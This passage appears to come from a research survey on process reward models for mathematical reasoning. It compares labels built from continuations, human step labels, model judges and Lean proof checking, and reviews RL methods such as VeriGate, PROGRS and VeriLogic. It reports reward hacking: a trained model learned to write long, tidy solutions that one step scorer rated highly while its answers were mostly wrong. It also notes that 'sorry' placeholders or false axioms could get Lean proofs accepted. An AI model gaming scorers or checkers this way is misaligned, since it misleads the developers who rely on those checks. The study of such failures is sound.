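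The second case uses the AIME problem about pairs of subsets. The solver correctly writes that each element belongs to both subsets in C(2n − 2, n − 1) pairs. The completer still has to simplify a ratio of two enormous numbers, and it makes an error in all eight endings, so the correct step gets 0/8, the lowest possible label.

| Step | Correct? | Right endings | Soft label | Hard label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
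| 14 × 12 = 158 | no | 5 of 8 | 0.625 | 1 |
| Each element is in both subsets in C(2n − 2, n − 1) pairs | yes | 0 of 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Father's daughter is brother (path continues to the mother) | no | 8 of 8 | 1 | 1 |

The last row shows the compensating error about Tom and Ruth. Every sensible ending gives the answer "mother", even if the mistake goes unnoticed.

More endings don't solve the problem. If each ending has a chance q of being right, the soft label approaches q as N grows, and the hard label is 1 with probability

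1 − (1 − q)^N

If each ending has probability q = 0.1 of reaching the correct answer, the chance that at least one does is 34% with four endings, 57% with eight and 99.9% with 64. These figures are the same for a wrong step that the completer repairs one time in ten and a correct step from which it reaches the right answer one time in ten. The labels therefore cannot distinguish the two steps, however many endings the completer writes.

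An example in *Math-Shepherd* illustrates this, apparently by accident. The task is to find the 13th term of an arithmetic sequence whose first term is 18 and whose first six terms have the same sum as its first seven. The paper presents a solution that reaches the right answer, −18, as a success for the scorer. But the solution's second step gives the sum of the first six terms as 108 + 30d, where d is the difference between neighbouring terms, and the correct sum is 108 + 15d. The mistake can cancel out because the two sums are equal when the seventh term, 18 + 6d, is zero, whatever the first six add up to. The scorer gave the incorrect step 0.85. It gave 0.53 to a different wrong sum, 90 + 15d, in a rejected solution that ended in a wrong answer.

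*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) notes that some researchers use the term "process reward model" for models that estimate the chance of a correct final answer, and others use it for models that judge whether a step is correct. Researchers also call the first kind a value model.

### How often the labels agree with people

Wang, Li and colleagues labelled 160 GSM8K steps by hand. With four endings per step from a 70-billion-parameter completer, the hard labels matched the hand labels 86% of the time. Accuracy fell when they added more endings. They attribute the drop to false positives, which is consistent with the formula.

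Agreement with human labels is much lower on harder problems. In *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested the hard labels on PRM800K, a set of MATH solutions with human step labels. Agreement was between 61% and 67% for seven models, and 63% for the largest, which has 32 billion parameters. A stronger model reaches the right answer from more of the correct steps, but it also recovers from more of the wrong ones, which are then labelled correct.

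Xie and colleagues also report scores from a model trained on such labels. In one solution, a step that wrongly treats 481 (13 × 37) as prime scores 88.9 out of 100. In another, a step that correctly converts a base-3 number scores 40.3.

For a broader test, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProcessBench*, collected 3,400 solutions by twelve open models and had people with doctoral-level mathematical expertise mark the first wrong step in each. They marked only the first because it is often unclear what counts as correct in a step that builds on a wrong one. Three annotators read each solution, and up to two more joined if they disagreed. The team discarded about 30% of solutions, mostly because no three annotators agreed.

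The share of right answers with a faulty step rose steeply with difficulty:

| Source of problems | Level | Right answers examined | With a faulty step | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | primary school | 200 | 7 | 3.5% |
| MATH | competition | 500 | 94 | 18.8% |
| OlympiadBench | olympiad | 500 | 161 | 32.2% |
| Omni-MATH | olympiad | 500 | 259 | 51.8% |

These rates matter for continuation labels because an ending counts as a success even if its own steps are faulty. If endings resemble these solutions, about half of the successes on Omni-MATH problems come from faulty reasoning. Zheng and colleagues point out that this could invalidate many labels on hard problems.

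### Continuations, model judges and people

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), who work on Alibaba's Qwen models, built a step scorer from continuations and found it poor at locating errors. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, they then compared three sources of labels. They trained the same 7-billion-parameter model separately on two sets of labels from continuations (the original *Math-Shepherd* data and a new set), on a language model's judgements of the solutions in the new set, and on the human labels in PRM800K.

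The table gives each scorer's F1 score on *ProcessBench*. This score combines how often the scorer finds the exact first error in a faulty solution with how often it passes a sound one. The last column shows how often the solution that the scorer rated highest out of eight had the right answer, averaged over seven other tests.

| Source of labels | Training examples | F1, all problems | F1, GSM8K | F1, Omni-MATH | Right answer picked |
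|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Math-Shepherd* continuations | 440,000 | 28.9 | 62.5 | 7.7 | 64.3% |
| New continuations | 860,000 | 40.1 | 74.0 | 19.8 | 65.9% |
| Model judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 60.9 | 36.1 | 65.3% |
| People | 264,000 | 56.5 | 68.2 | 44.3 | 64.9% |

The scorer trained on human labels detected errors best, with the fewest training examples. The scorer trained on labels from the new continuations did best on GSM8K, where a completer can solve most problems, and far worse on olympiad problems. On Omni-MATH, it found the first error in 12% of faulty solutions and passed only 54% of sound ones, so it made both kinds of mistake shown in the worked cases. The scorer trained on *Math-Shepherd* data passed 95% of sound solutions but found the first error in only 4% of faulty ones.

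The last column nearly reverses the order. The scorer trained on new continuations was best at picking right answers, and the one trained on human labels was a point behind. None of them beat a majority vote, which was right 66.2% of the time. The differences are small, but the reversal makes sense because this test penalizes a scorer for rejecting a faulty solution that has the right answer.

### Do step scorers end up judging answers?

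Zhang and colleagues also ran several published scorers on the 521 *ProcessBench* solutions with right answers but faulty steps. Averaged over the four sources of problems, the scorer trained on *Math-Shepherd* data found the error in 3.8% of cases, compared with 38.2% for the one trained on human labels. The low figure follows almost directly from how the labels are defined, because a faulty step in such a solution has already led to the right answer once, so at least one of eight new endings will probably reach it too.

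They suspected that tuning scorers to pick right answers leads them to score answers rather than steps. To test this, they checked which step each scorer scored lowest, because that score largely determines how it ranks a solution. Four published scorers, including *Math-Shepherd*'s, gave their lowest score to the last step, where the answer usually appears, in more than 40% of solutions.

This fits their suspicion, but an accurate forecast of success would behave similarly. A solution heading for a wrong answer still has some chance of being corrected at every step until the last, where the forecast drops to zero. The scorer may therefore be forecasting success as it was trained to do, without any drift during tuning. Another of their results supports this reading. Scorers trained on continuations picked more right answers when solutions were scored by the last step alone than by the lowest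 step score or the product of the step scores, while the opposite was true for scorers trained on judgements by people or models.

### Attempts to clean up the labels

One remedy is to keep a label only if a second method gives the same result. Zhang and colleagues had a 72-billion-parameter model judge every step, and kept only the solutions where the first error it found was at the same step as the one inferred from continuations. This left about 40% of the solutions, but a scorer trained on them found errors about as well as one trained on all of the model's labels. Their published 7-billion-parameter scorer, trained on 1.5 million examples filtered this way, reached an F1 of 73.5.

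Xie and colleagues use a language model to find endings that reach the right answer by explicitly correcting a mistaken step, and they count those endings as failures. The false step about the pens would then get 0/8 instead of 5/8. This filter raised their scorer's F1 from 30.4 to 44.3. Further training, in which the scorer's own predictions replaced labels that differed strongly from them, raised it to 57.4. But the filter detects only explicit corrections, so it would miss "father's daughter is brother".

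Weak completers cause the opposite error. *SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found that labels placed the first error too early mainly on problems the completer could seldom solve. It leaves out such problems. For steps shortly before the supposed error, it divides the share of completions that reach the right answer by the completer's success rate from the start of the problem, capped at 1. If the completer normally solves a problem half the time and still does so after a certain step, the step gets 1 instead of 0.5. A scorer trained on these labels reached an F1 of 59.1, slightly above the 56.5 of a scorer trained on human labels.

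It is less clear how to treat a step with only one or two right endings. *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026) found that positively labelled steps with very few right endings behave like mislabelled wrong steps and harm training. Yet when Zhang and colleagues required more than one right ending out of eight for a positive label, their scorers got worse. Both findings could hold if some of these steps are mistakes that were later corrected and others are correct steps on hard problems. In that case, it may be better to leave them out than to label them all right or all wrong.

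Human labels are still useful. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) also reports a very low F1 for a scorer trained on inferred labels, and concludes that step annotations remain particularly important for locating errors.

### What a step's promise is good for

Searching for a solution means choosing which unfinished attempt to continue. An estimate of success helps because it ranks attempts by how likely they are to produce a right answer. Judging whether steps are correct helps little, because a solver can restate the question or expand a bracket without making a mistake and be no closer to the answer, while an attempt with a small slip may be nearly finished. The estimate depends on the completer, but that doesn't matter here as long as the same model continues the search.

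Zhang and colleagues used their correctness scorers to guide a search in which the model proposed eight candidates for each step and continued from the highest-scoring one. With the larger scorer, this reached 66.6% on average, nearly the same as the 66.5% from writing eight complete solutions and picking one with a whole-solution scorer. They suggest that value models would suit search better, because the step most likely to be correct may not lead to the answer. They also propose combining the two kinds of score, but they tested neither idea.

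### Combining step scores with the answer check

Step scores could also help reinforcement learning with problems on which every attempt fails, because these give GRPO no learning signal. In *VeriGate*, Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) report that a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters failed every attempt on 46% of the MATH training problems, and still did on 40% after one pass through the data.

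Replacing the answer check with step scores is risky. When Agrawal and colleagues rewarded this model with the product of its step scores, it averaged 10.0% on six tests, compared with 24.8% for ordinary GRPO. A larger model lost only about one point. In a separate run on hard problems, the trained model's solutions averaged 0.51 on the scorer used for its rewards but 0.03 on *Math-Shepherd*'s scorer, and its answers were right less than 2% of the time. It had learned to write solutions that scored well on one particular scorer, often long and neatly structured ones.

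VeriGate therefore uses step scores only when all eight attempts at a problem are wrong. If some are right and some wrong, training proceeds as in ordinary GRPO. If all are wrong, each step receives the sum of its own score and the scores of all later steps:

c_j = r_j + r_(j+1) + … + r_S

where r_j is the score of step j and S is the number of steps. The method then subtracts the average of these sums over all eight attempts and divides by their standard deviation, so a step gains only if its sum is above average.

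| Model | Ordinary GRPO | Product of step scores | VeriGate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 24.8% | 10.0% | 27.8% |
| 7 billion parameters | 42.0% | 40.9% | 43.6% |

These are averages over the six tests. The paper's headline gains of about 20% and 12% are averages of relative improvements, which give a lot of weight to tests with low scores. More than two-thirds of the smaller model's gain comes from one test, AMC. A third of the larger model's gain comes from a 3.3-point rise on AIME 2024, which is one problem out of 30.

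The sums also favour long solutions. If every step scores 0.8, the first step gets 4 in a five-step attempt and 8 in a ten-step attempt, although the reasoning is no better. Agrawal and colleagues prove that raising all the sums by the same amount doesn't affect training. But if the model learns to raise every step's score by the same amount, the sums rise most for early steps in long attempts, so the proof doesn't rule out this form of cheating.

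VeriGate does nothing about right answers with faulty steps, which it rewards just as ordinary GRPO does.

*Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Rezaei Ravari, Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026) presents PROGRS, a method that can treat them differently. PROGRS adds a step-based score to the usual advantage for every solution. Solutions with right answers keep their full score, so a sound one can earn more than a lucky one. For wrong answers, PROGRS first subtracts the average score of all the wrong attempts at the same problem, so that fluent but wrong solutions gain nothing as a group.

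In one example, the model had to find the largest value of (wx + xy + yz)/(w² + x² + y² + z²) for positive numbers. It assumed all four numbers were equal and got 3/4, but the true maximum is (1 + √5)/4, or about 0.81. The solution still scored 0.736 because it was tidy. Subtracting the wrong attempts' average score of 0.643 reduced its bonus to 0.093. *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents* (2026) similarly adds a step-based term to the final-answer term when training agents that operate computer programs.

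On MATH-500, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with PROGRS scored 74.9%, compared with 69.7% for one trained on final answers alone with twice as many attempts per problem. How well PROGRS separates sound solutions from lucky ones depends on its scorer, a modified version of the Qwen team's 7-billion-parameter scorer. The original found the error in 54% of the *ProcessBench* solutions with right answers and faulty steps. Rezaei Ravari and colleagues measured success by final answers, so it is unknown whether their model also produced fewer lucky solutions.

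## Checking the steps themselves: people, model judges and proof checkers

Labels from continuations measure how often a model can get from a step to the right answer. Finding out whether the step itself is correct requires examining it. People can do this, as can language models acting as judges and, if the reasoning is in a formal language, programs called proof checkers.

### People as step checkers

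Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, compared answer checks with step checks on GSM8K's school word problems. They trained two versions of a model with 70 billion parameters. The first used the STaR loop, learning from its own solutions that reached the right final answer. The second learned to imitate the dataset's human-written solutions. Each version wrote 96 solutions to each test problem, and the researchers picked a random solution from those that gave the most common answer.

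The two versions got almost the same share of answers wrong, 23.5% and 22.3%. Human raters read solutions to 200 problems that each version had answered correctly. They found a major mistake in 19.8% of the first version's solutions and 11.4% of the second's. The table applies these rates to 1,000 problems.

| Model learned from | Right answers | Faulty | Sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own solutions with right answers | 765 | 151 | 614 |
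| Solutions written by people | 777 | 89 | 688 |

The second version leads by 7.4 percentage points in sound solutions but by only 1.2 points in accuracy. Accuracy counts both sound and lucky solutions, so the first version's extra lucky solutions make up for most of the sound ones it lacks.

One of its faulty solutions concerns how many face masks a man uses in two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. The model correctly calculates that he uses six masks a day, then multiplies by two to get the right answer, 12. But the sentence connecting the two calculations, in which he "goes out 6 face masks every day", makes no sense.

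The size of the gap is uncertain because the raters often disagreed. If a mistake counts only when both raters saw it, 7.9% and 4.8% of solutions are faulty. If one rater is enough, the figures are 31.7% and 18.0%. The comparison also can't separate the effect of correct steps from that of well-written English, because the second version learned from both at the same time.

Uesato and colleagues also trained two scorers to choose among the 96 solutions. They trained one on 1,560 solutions in which people had marked the first major mistake, and the other only on whether each solution's final answer was right. For the model that had imitated people, the first scorer reduced the faulty share from 11.4% to 3.5%, and the second reduced it to 4.4%.

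The second scorer had evidently learned something about steps, because its predictions agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time but with the final-answer labels, which it was trained on, only 77% of the time. The researchers suspect that recognising a correct step is easier for a scorer than working out the answer. They warn that the result may not hold elsewhere, because in school mathematics wrong steps seldom lead to right answers. On the hardest problems in *ProcessBench*, about half of the right answers came with a faulty step, so a final-answer label would be much weaker evidence about the steps.

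### Many more labels on harder problems

In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI repeated the comparison with a stronger model and the harder MATH problems. They hired people to label each step as positive, negative or neutral, and for most of the project the labellers stopped at the first negative step. To qualify, applicants had to match the researchers' labels on at least 75% of 30 test questions. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, contains about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions.

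For each of 500 MATH problems, a scorer trained on these labels chose one of 1,860 solutions, and its choice had the right answer 78.2% of the time. The researchers also tested it on 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, which the model could not have seen in training. With 100 solutions per question, the step scorer was right on 72.9% of the questions, compared with 63.8% for a scorer trained on final answers and 61.3% for a majority vote.

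The two scorers had learned from different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues ran a more controlled experiment with smaller models. They labelled the same solutions in three ways, using the large step scorer in place of people:

- a label for each step up to the first mistake
- one label for the whole solution, positive only if the large scorer accepted every step
- one label for the whole solution, positive if the final answer was right

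Labels that locate the mistake in a solution produced the best scorers, and labels based only on the final answer produced the worst. In between were labels that judge the steps but mark only the whole solution right or wrong. These and the final-answer labels both give one label per solution, so the difference in their results comes mainly from solutions with right answers and faulty steps, which only the final-answer check accepts.

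These results seem to conflict with the earlier study, in which step labels hardly improved accuracy. Lightman and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of labels. In their experiments, a small set of step labels gave similar accuracy to a large set of answer labels, and larger sets of step labels gave higher accuracy.

But the OpenAI team measured success by the final answers of the chosen solutions, so the results do not show how many of those solutions were sound. PRM800K is also a poor source of lucky answers. To get more information from each label, the team mostly showed people convincing solutions with wrong answers, and only about 14% of the labelled solutions reached the right answer. This may be one reason the scorer that the Qwen team trained on PRM800K found only 38% of the errors behind right answers in *ProcessBench*.

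### How well people agree

People often find it hard to say where a solution first goes wrong. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) trained six annotators with a video and worked examples, then had them independently read the same 18 solutions to difficult physics questions. Pairs of annotators agreed 86% of the time on whether a solution contained an error, but only 43% of the time on the exact step. They were within one step of each other 64% of the time. Expert time was also short, and physicists labelled only 174 of the 237 solutions in the main study.

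Readers who know the answer may also be less careful. The raters in the 2022 study had a full reference solution. OpenAI's labellers saw the correct final answer because the team thought it would help labellers notice their own misunderstandings. Tests on language models show that this information can strongly affect a verdict.

### Judges that approve flawed solutions

Model judges can read far more solutions than experts can, and both rubric rewards and ParaStepVerifier depend on them. Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, tested whether such judges notice bad reasoning when the answer is right. They took correct solutions to GSM8K, MATH and *ProcessBench* problems and spoiled the reasoning in one of four ways:

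- removing a fact from the question that the solution still uses
- shuffling the steps
- deleting an essential step
- replacing the argument with a circular one

The final answer stayed the same, and the researchers checked every case by hand. Nine models were given instructions and six graded examples, then graded the solutions from 0 to 3. Any grade below 3 counted as detecting the flaw. For comparison, 195 American adults did similar tasks on the easier GSM8K problems.

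| Task | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Solve the problem | at least 94.7% | 80.8% |
| Give a sound solution full marks | at least 90.5% | 83.1% |
| Mark down a solution with bad reasoning and a wrong answer | at least 97.4% | 80.3% |
| Mark down a solution with bad reasoning and the right answer | 25.2% to 83.4% | 74.5% |

In the last row, OpenAI's o1 (2024) scored lowest, GPT-5 scored 51.6%, and Claude Fable 5 scored highest. People scored only about six points lower at judging than at solving, but they were less reliable than the models on the first three tasks. Claude Fable 5 also did better than people on the last task, although the problems it was given included harder ones.

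Some of the models' failures depend on how much detail a solution has to include. All the models did poorly when an essential step was missing, and people were also close to chance on those cases. A reader who can fill in a missing step may not regard it as an error. But the instructions said to deduct marks for such gaps, so the models still failed to apply the standard they were given.

The circular arguments are more clearly defective. In one problem, Jeff has 60 vehicles, with twice as many cars as trucks, and the task is to find the number of trucks. The spoiled solution invokes a "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium" and states that the number must be 20. GPT-6 Astra wrote out the missing equation, t + 2t = 60, treated the solution as equivalent to it, and gave full marks. This is generous, because the solution never shows how to find 20, but not absurd, because it does mention that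 20 and its double make 60.

The judges often solved the problem themselves and compared answers instead of following the steps. Others followed the steps but made up justifications for odd ones. The judges also used more tokens to grade these flawed solutions than to solve the problems, so a model judge does not necessarily save computation. Models trained specifically to score steps failed in similar ways.

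### Changing the answer and nothing else

A judge might approve these solutions because it misses the flaw, regardless of the final answer. To test this, Sun and colleagues took flawed solutions that four open-weight models had approved and added 1 to the final answer, leaving the reasoning unchanged. A judge that had assessed only the reasoning would have given the same verdict.

The researchers also made the change inside the models. As a model reads, it turns each word or number into activations, the internal values it uses to calculate. The researchers recorded the activations for the wrong answer, then substituted them for those of the right answer as the model read the original solution. The text still contained the right answer, but the model processed it as if it were the wrong one.

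| Judge | Verdicts that changed after editing the answer | After replacing its activations in all layers | After replacing them in one layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-oss-20B | 69.8% | 55.6% | 14.2% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 80.5% | 80.5% | 47.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 50.5% | 52.2% | 27.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 87.3% | 85.6% | 44.1% |

So the right answer caused at least part of the judges' approval. Random variation between two readings can hardly explain the result, because replacing one layer in GPT-oss-20B changed only 14.2% of its verdicts. The judges had some reason to reject the edited solutions, since a wrong final number is an error. But they had accepted the solutions before the edit, when the reasoning was already bad enough to reject.

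Sun and colleagues also trained a probe, a simple classifier, to tell valid from invalid reasoning using the activations of GPT-oss-20B. It was right about 89% of the time on solutions that the model had judged correctly, but did worse than chance on flawed solutions that the model had accepted as valid. As the model wrote its assessment of these flawed solutions, the probe's estimate that they were valid rose from about 50% to over 80%. When the researchers replaced the answer's activations, the estimate fell.

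They suspect that training on final answers causes this bias, but they did not compare models trained differently. The answer does not explain every failure. About half of Qwen3-4B's approvals remained after the change, and detection rates varied widely between the four kinds of flaw.

### When the judge knows the answer

Yeadon and colleagues studied errors that models make naturally. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each wrote solutions to 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions. Physicists and language models labelled the 237 solutions separately, and the lead author settled disagreements without seeing the source of each label.

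Of the solutions, 130 were sound, 83 had wrong answers, and 24 had right answers but contained a false step. These counts give s = 0.55, c1 = 1 and c0 = 0.22 in the soundness formula. A right answer came from a sound solution 84% of the time, compared with the 67% calculated from *Reasoning Jury*. The difference is partly because the physics labels did not count an omitted derivation as an error.

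Most of the 24 errors had no bearing on the argument. Eight were in abandoned attempts or were later repaired, seven were in side remarks, and seven were slips in calculation that did not change the answer. The other two solutions failed to support their answers. One of them was for a question that asked which property of a violin changes when a player fits a mute, and whether it goes up or down. The model answered "down" because the amplitude of a vibration falls. The correct property was frequency, which also goes down, but for a different reason. If only such failures count, 2 of the 154 right answers, or about 1%, came from faulty reasoning.

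Model judges, ranging from the small Qwen3-32B to Claude Fable 5, made eight other judgements of each solution. Each judge read the solutions once without the correct answer and once with it. The second prompt included a warning that a solution can reach the correct answer and still contain a false step. The main measure was balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faulty solutions that a judge flags and the share of sound ones that it passes. Guessing gives 0.5.

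Knowing the answer raised the judges' balanced accuracy from 0.64 to 0.80, but nearly all of the extra errors they found were in solutions with wrong answers. The share of those solutions they flagged rose by 30 percentage points, while the share they flagged of solutions with right answers and false steps fell by 8 points. There were only 24 solutions of the second kind, so the true effect on them could be anything from a drop of 20 points to a rise of 3. This is not good evidence that the judges got worse at catching false steps behind right answers, and it gives no reason to think they got better.

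A program that compares only final answers would score 0.89 on this test, well above the judges' average, without finding any of the 24 hidden errors. On solutions with right answers, where such a program can't detect errors, the judges' average balanced accuracy was 0.59 when they weren't given the answer and 0.60 when they were, only a little better than the 0.5 expected by chance.

Yeadon and colleagues then gave seven of the judges 82 solutions with wrong answers and presented each solution's own answer as the correct one. The share that the judges flagged was 66 percentage points lower than when they had the true answer, and 39 points lower than when they had no answer. The best judges were affected too. Claude Fable 5 flagged 83% of these solutions when it had no answer and 19% when it had the false one.

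When given a false answer, the judges often approved solutions in which they had already found the error. In 177 cases, a judge had identified the exact first false step without seeing the answer. Given the true answer, the judges approved only two of these solutions, but given the false one, they approved 98. When the researchers paired sound solutions with a false answer, the share that the judges flagged rose by 58 percentage points. In 83% of the newly flagged cases, the judges blamed a step in the middle of the solution instead of reporting that the answers did not match.

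A judge can reasonably take a reliable answer into account. In this dataset, learning that the answer was right raised the probability of sound reasoning from 55% to 84%. But if a developer has already filtered the solutions by their final answers, the judge's approval partly repeats that check, and the developer counts the same evidence twice. Withholding the answer from the judge avoids some of this double counting, although the judge may still work out the answer itself, as many did in the tests by Sun and colleagues.

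Answer keys can also be wrong outside experiments. Of the 99 questions that Yeadon and colleagues reviewed closely, 16 had an answer key that was wrong or made no physical sense. A solution that reproduces a mistake in the key would pass a final-answer check, and a judge that relied on the key would probably accept it too.

### What a proof checker certifies

A proof checker works without an answer key. One common choice is Lean, a programming language for mathematics. The user states a theorem and gives a proof, usually as a series of commands. Lean turns the commands into a complete formal proof, and its kernel, a small core program, checks every inference against fixed logical rules. If any inference fails, the kernel rejects the proof.

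Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VeriLogic*, give a short example. The question is whether Elian has bad taste, and the premises are a list of facts and rules about him. The Lean proof that he does not goes roughly as follows:

1. Elian appreciates culture, so he travels extensively, so he becomes experienced.
2. Because he is experienced, he cannot both lack refinement and be sophisticated. He is sophisticated, so he does not lack refinement.
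3. He either lacks refinement or has good taste, so he has good taste.
4. He cannot have both good taste and bad taste, so he does not have bad taste.

The last step refers to the result of the third. If the author deleted the third step or moved it to the end, Lean would report an error. Lean would also reject the other two flaws in the test by Sun and colleagues, a missing premise and a conclusion that appears in its own justification.

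A proof checker that accepts the whole proof has therefore certified every step in it. A solver can guess the answer to a numerical question and write anything before it, but a theorem's conclusion is known from the start, so only the steps leading to it are in doubt. Errors also cannot cancel out. A solver who wanted to use 14 × 12 = 158 would first have to prove it, and could not because it is false.

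The guarantee depends on Lean itself. A reply to Young's question in *What lean can't do* (2022), a thread on the forum for Lean users, explains that an accepted proof is correct as long as Lean's logic and kernel are free of contradictions, and nobody knows of any. The kernel can also make the harmless mistake of rejecting a valid proof. The mathematician Floris van Doorn acknowledges this in a thread in the Zulip Chat Archive (2019), but writes that he had never come across such a case and that adding more detail solves the problem.

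Authors can also weaken the guarantee. The manual for Lean describes a placeholder called "sorry" that can prove any statement and should not appear in a finished proof. An author may also add axioms, which are statements Lean accepts without proof. If someone adds "father's daughter is brother" as an axiom, Lean will accept the derivation that Ruth is Tom's mother. Every inference is valid, but the rule is false, as in Aristotle's argument about stones and animals.

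The Lean Language Reference's *Axioms* warns that false axioms undermine proofs, and notes that Lean records which axioms each proof uses so that people can inspect them. The reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes honest attempts, where the danger is an accidental mistake, from proofs that may be designed to mislead, which need further checks. Proofs from a model that is rewarded whenever Lean accepts them arguably belong in the second group, because training reinforces any trick that gets a proof accepted.

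### Does the theorem mean what its author intended?

Lean checks a proof of the formal statement, but it can't check whether that statement says what its author meant. In the earlier problem about the largest possible value of |a| + |b| + |c| for a quadratic that stays between −1 and 1, Qwen2.5-Math-7B showed that 17 is possible but not that nothing larger is. If someone translated the problem into Lean as "there is such a quadratic for which the sum is 17", Lean would accept a proof based on the model's example, although the theorem leaves out the hard half of the question. A faithful translation would also state that the sum never exceeds 17, and the model's solution would fail because it doesn't prove this.

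The same issue arises with major results. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced, with a Lean proof, that their AI models had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a 27-year-old conjecture about how much time computers need to solve certain logic problems. *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026) pointed out that people still need to check what the formal statement of a machine-checked proof means.

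According to Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026), OpenAI's Lean proof covers a weaker theorem than the one the company announced. Lean's acceptance is therefore evidence for the weaker theorem, and the rest of the announced theorem depends on the written argument. For Anthropic's result, AI models compared the Lean proof with the printed one, according to the company's own paper. Lean certifies the steps of the formal proof, but the claim that it matches the printed proof depends on the models' judgment.

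Most readers will learn the argument from the printed informal explanation, so it matters that the explanation matches the formal proof. The explanation can contain a wrong step even if the formal proof beside it is correct, and Lean would not detect the error because it checks only the formal proof.

### Rewarding proofs as well as answers

*VeriLogic* uses Lean to train models on logic questions like the one about Elian. Each question gives some premises and a statement, and the model must decide whether the statement is true, false or unknown. Before answering, the model writes three separate pieces of reasoning, which the paper calls paths. In one, it argues that the statement is true and includes a Lean proof of it. In another, it argues that the statement is false and includes a Lean proof of its negation. In the third, it argues that the premises do not settle the matter. The model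 leaves out the proof for a path it rejects.

The whole response earns a reward for a right answer in the right format. Each path also earns its own reward:

path reward = λₚ · (verdict is right) + λᵥ · (Lean accepts the proof) + λ_c · (verdict, proof and answer agree)

Each bracket is 1 or 0, and the three λs set the weights. The "unknown" path has no proof, so the middle term does not apply to it. The method turns these rewards into advantages, as GRPO does. The whole response's advantage applies to all its tokens, while a path's advantage applies only to the tokens in that path.

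When two responses correctly label a statement true but Lean accepts only one of their proofs, ordinary GRPO gives them the same reward. VeriLogic gives the response with the failed proof a lower reward, because it earns credit for its verdict but none for the proof or for agreement.

The trained model can also use Lean when it answers questions. If Lean rejects a proof, the model reads the error message and tries again, up to three times. The table gives average accuracy on six sets of logic questions, with the premises already translated into Lean.

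| Model | Before training | GRPO on final answers | VeriLogic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 90.0% | 92.7% | 96.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 76.7% | 81.0% | 90.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 56.5% | 61.1% | 67.4% |

Rewarding the proofs accounts for only a small part of these gains. For Qwen3-8B, the new rewards raised accuracy from 92.7% to 93.7%, and the repairs at test time, which ordinary GRPO did not have, added the other 2.9 points. Training with random rewards gave 91.9%, so even the gain from rewarding right answers was modest. Translating into Lean helped much more, raising accuracy from 80.7% to 90.0% before any training.

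The path rewards do affect what the model learns. When Chen and colleagues swapped the advantages of the "true" and "false" paths, accuracy fell to 72.8%. When they applied each path's advantage to the whole response, accuracy was 90.8%, lower than with ordinary GRPO. A step check seems to help only if its reward is applied to the part of the response that was checked.

The choice of questions also favoured the method, because it excluded problems that are hard to express or prove in Lean. The researchers used AI tools to translate the questions into Lean and kept only those whose translation passed its checks. If the correct answer was "true" or "false", they also required a proof that Lean accepted.

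A translation that passes Lean's checks is well formed but may still misrepresent the original, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. When error messages guided the repairs, the share of translations that passed rose from 58.0% to 99.6%, and the share of successful proofs rose from 42.3% to 76.4%. The researchers also note that two failed proofs do not make "unknown" the right answer, since the model may have missed a proof that exists. For questions where "unknown" is correct, training still relies on the answer key.

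The checks cover the model's verdicts and proofs, but "they do not independently verify every natural-language reasoning step". A model could write that Elian has good taste because he travels, put a valid Lean proof next to that sentence, and earn the full reward. Chen and colleagues measured only the accuracy of the answers, so we don't know whether the training made the written reasoning sounder.
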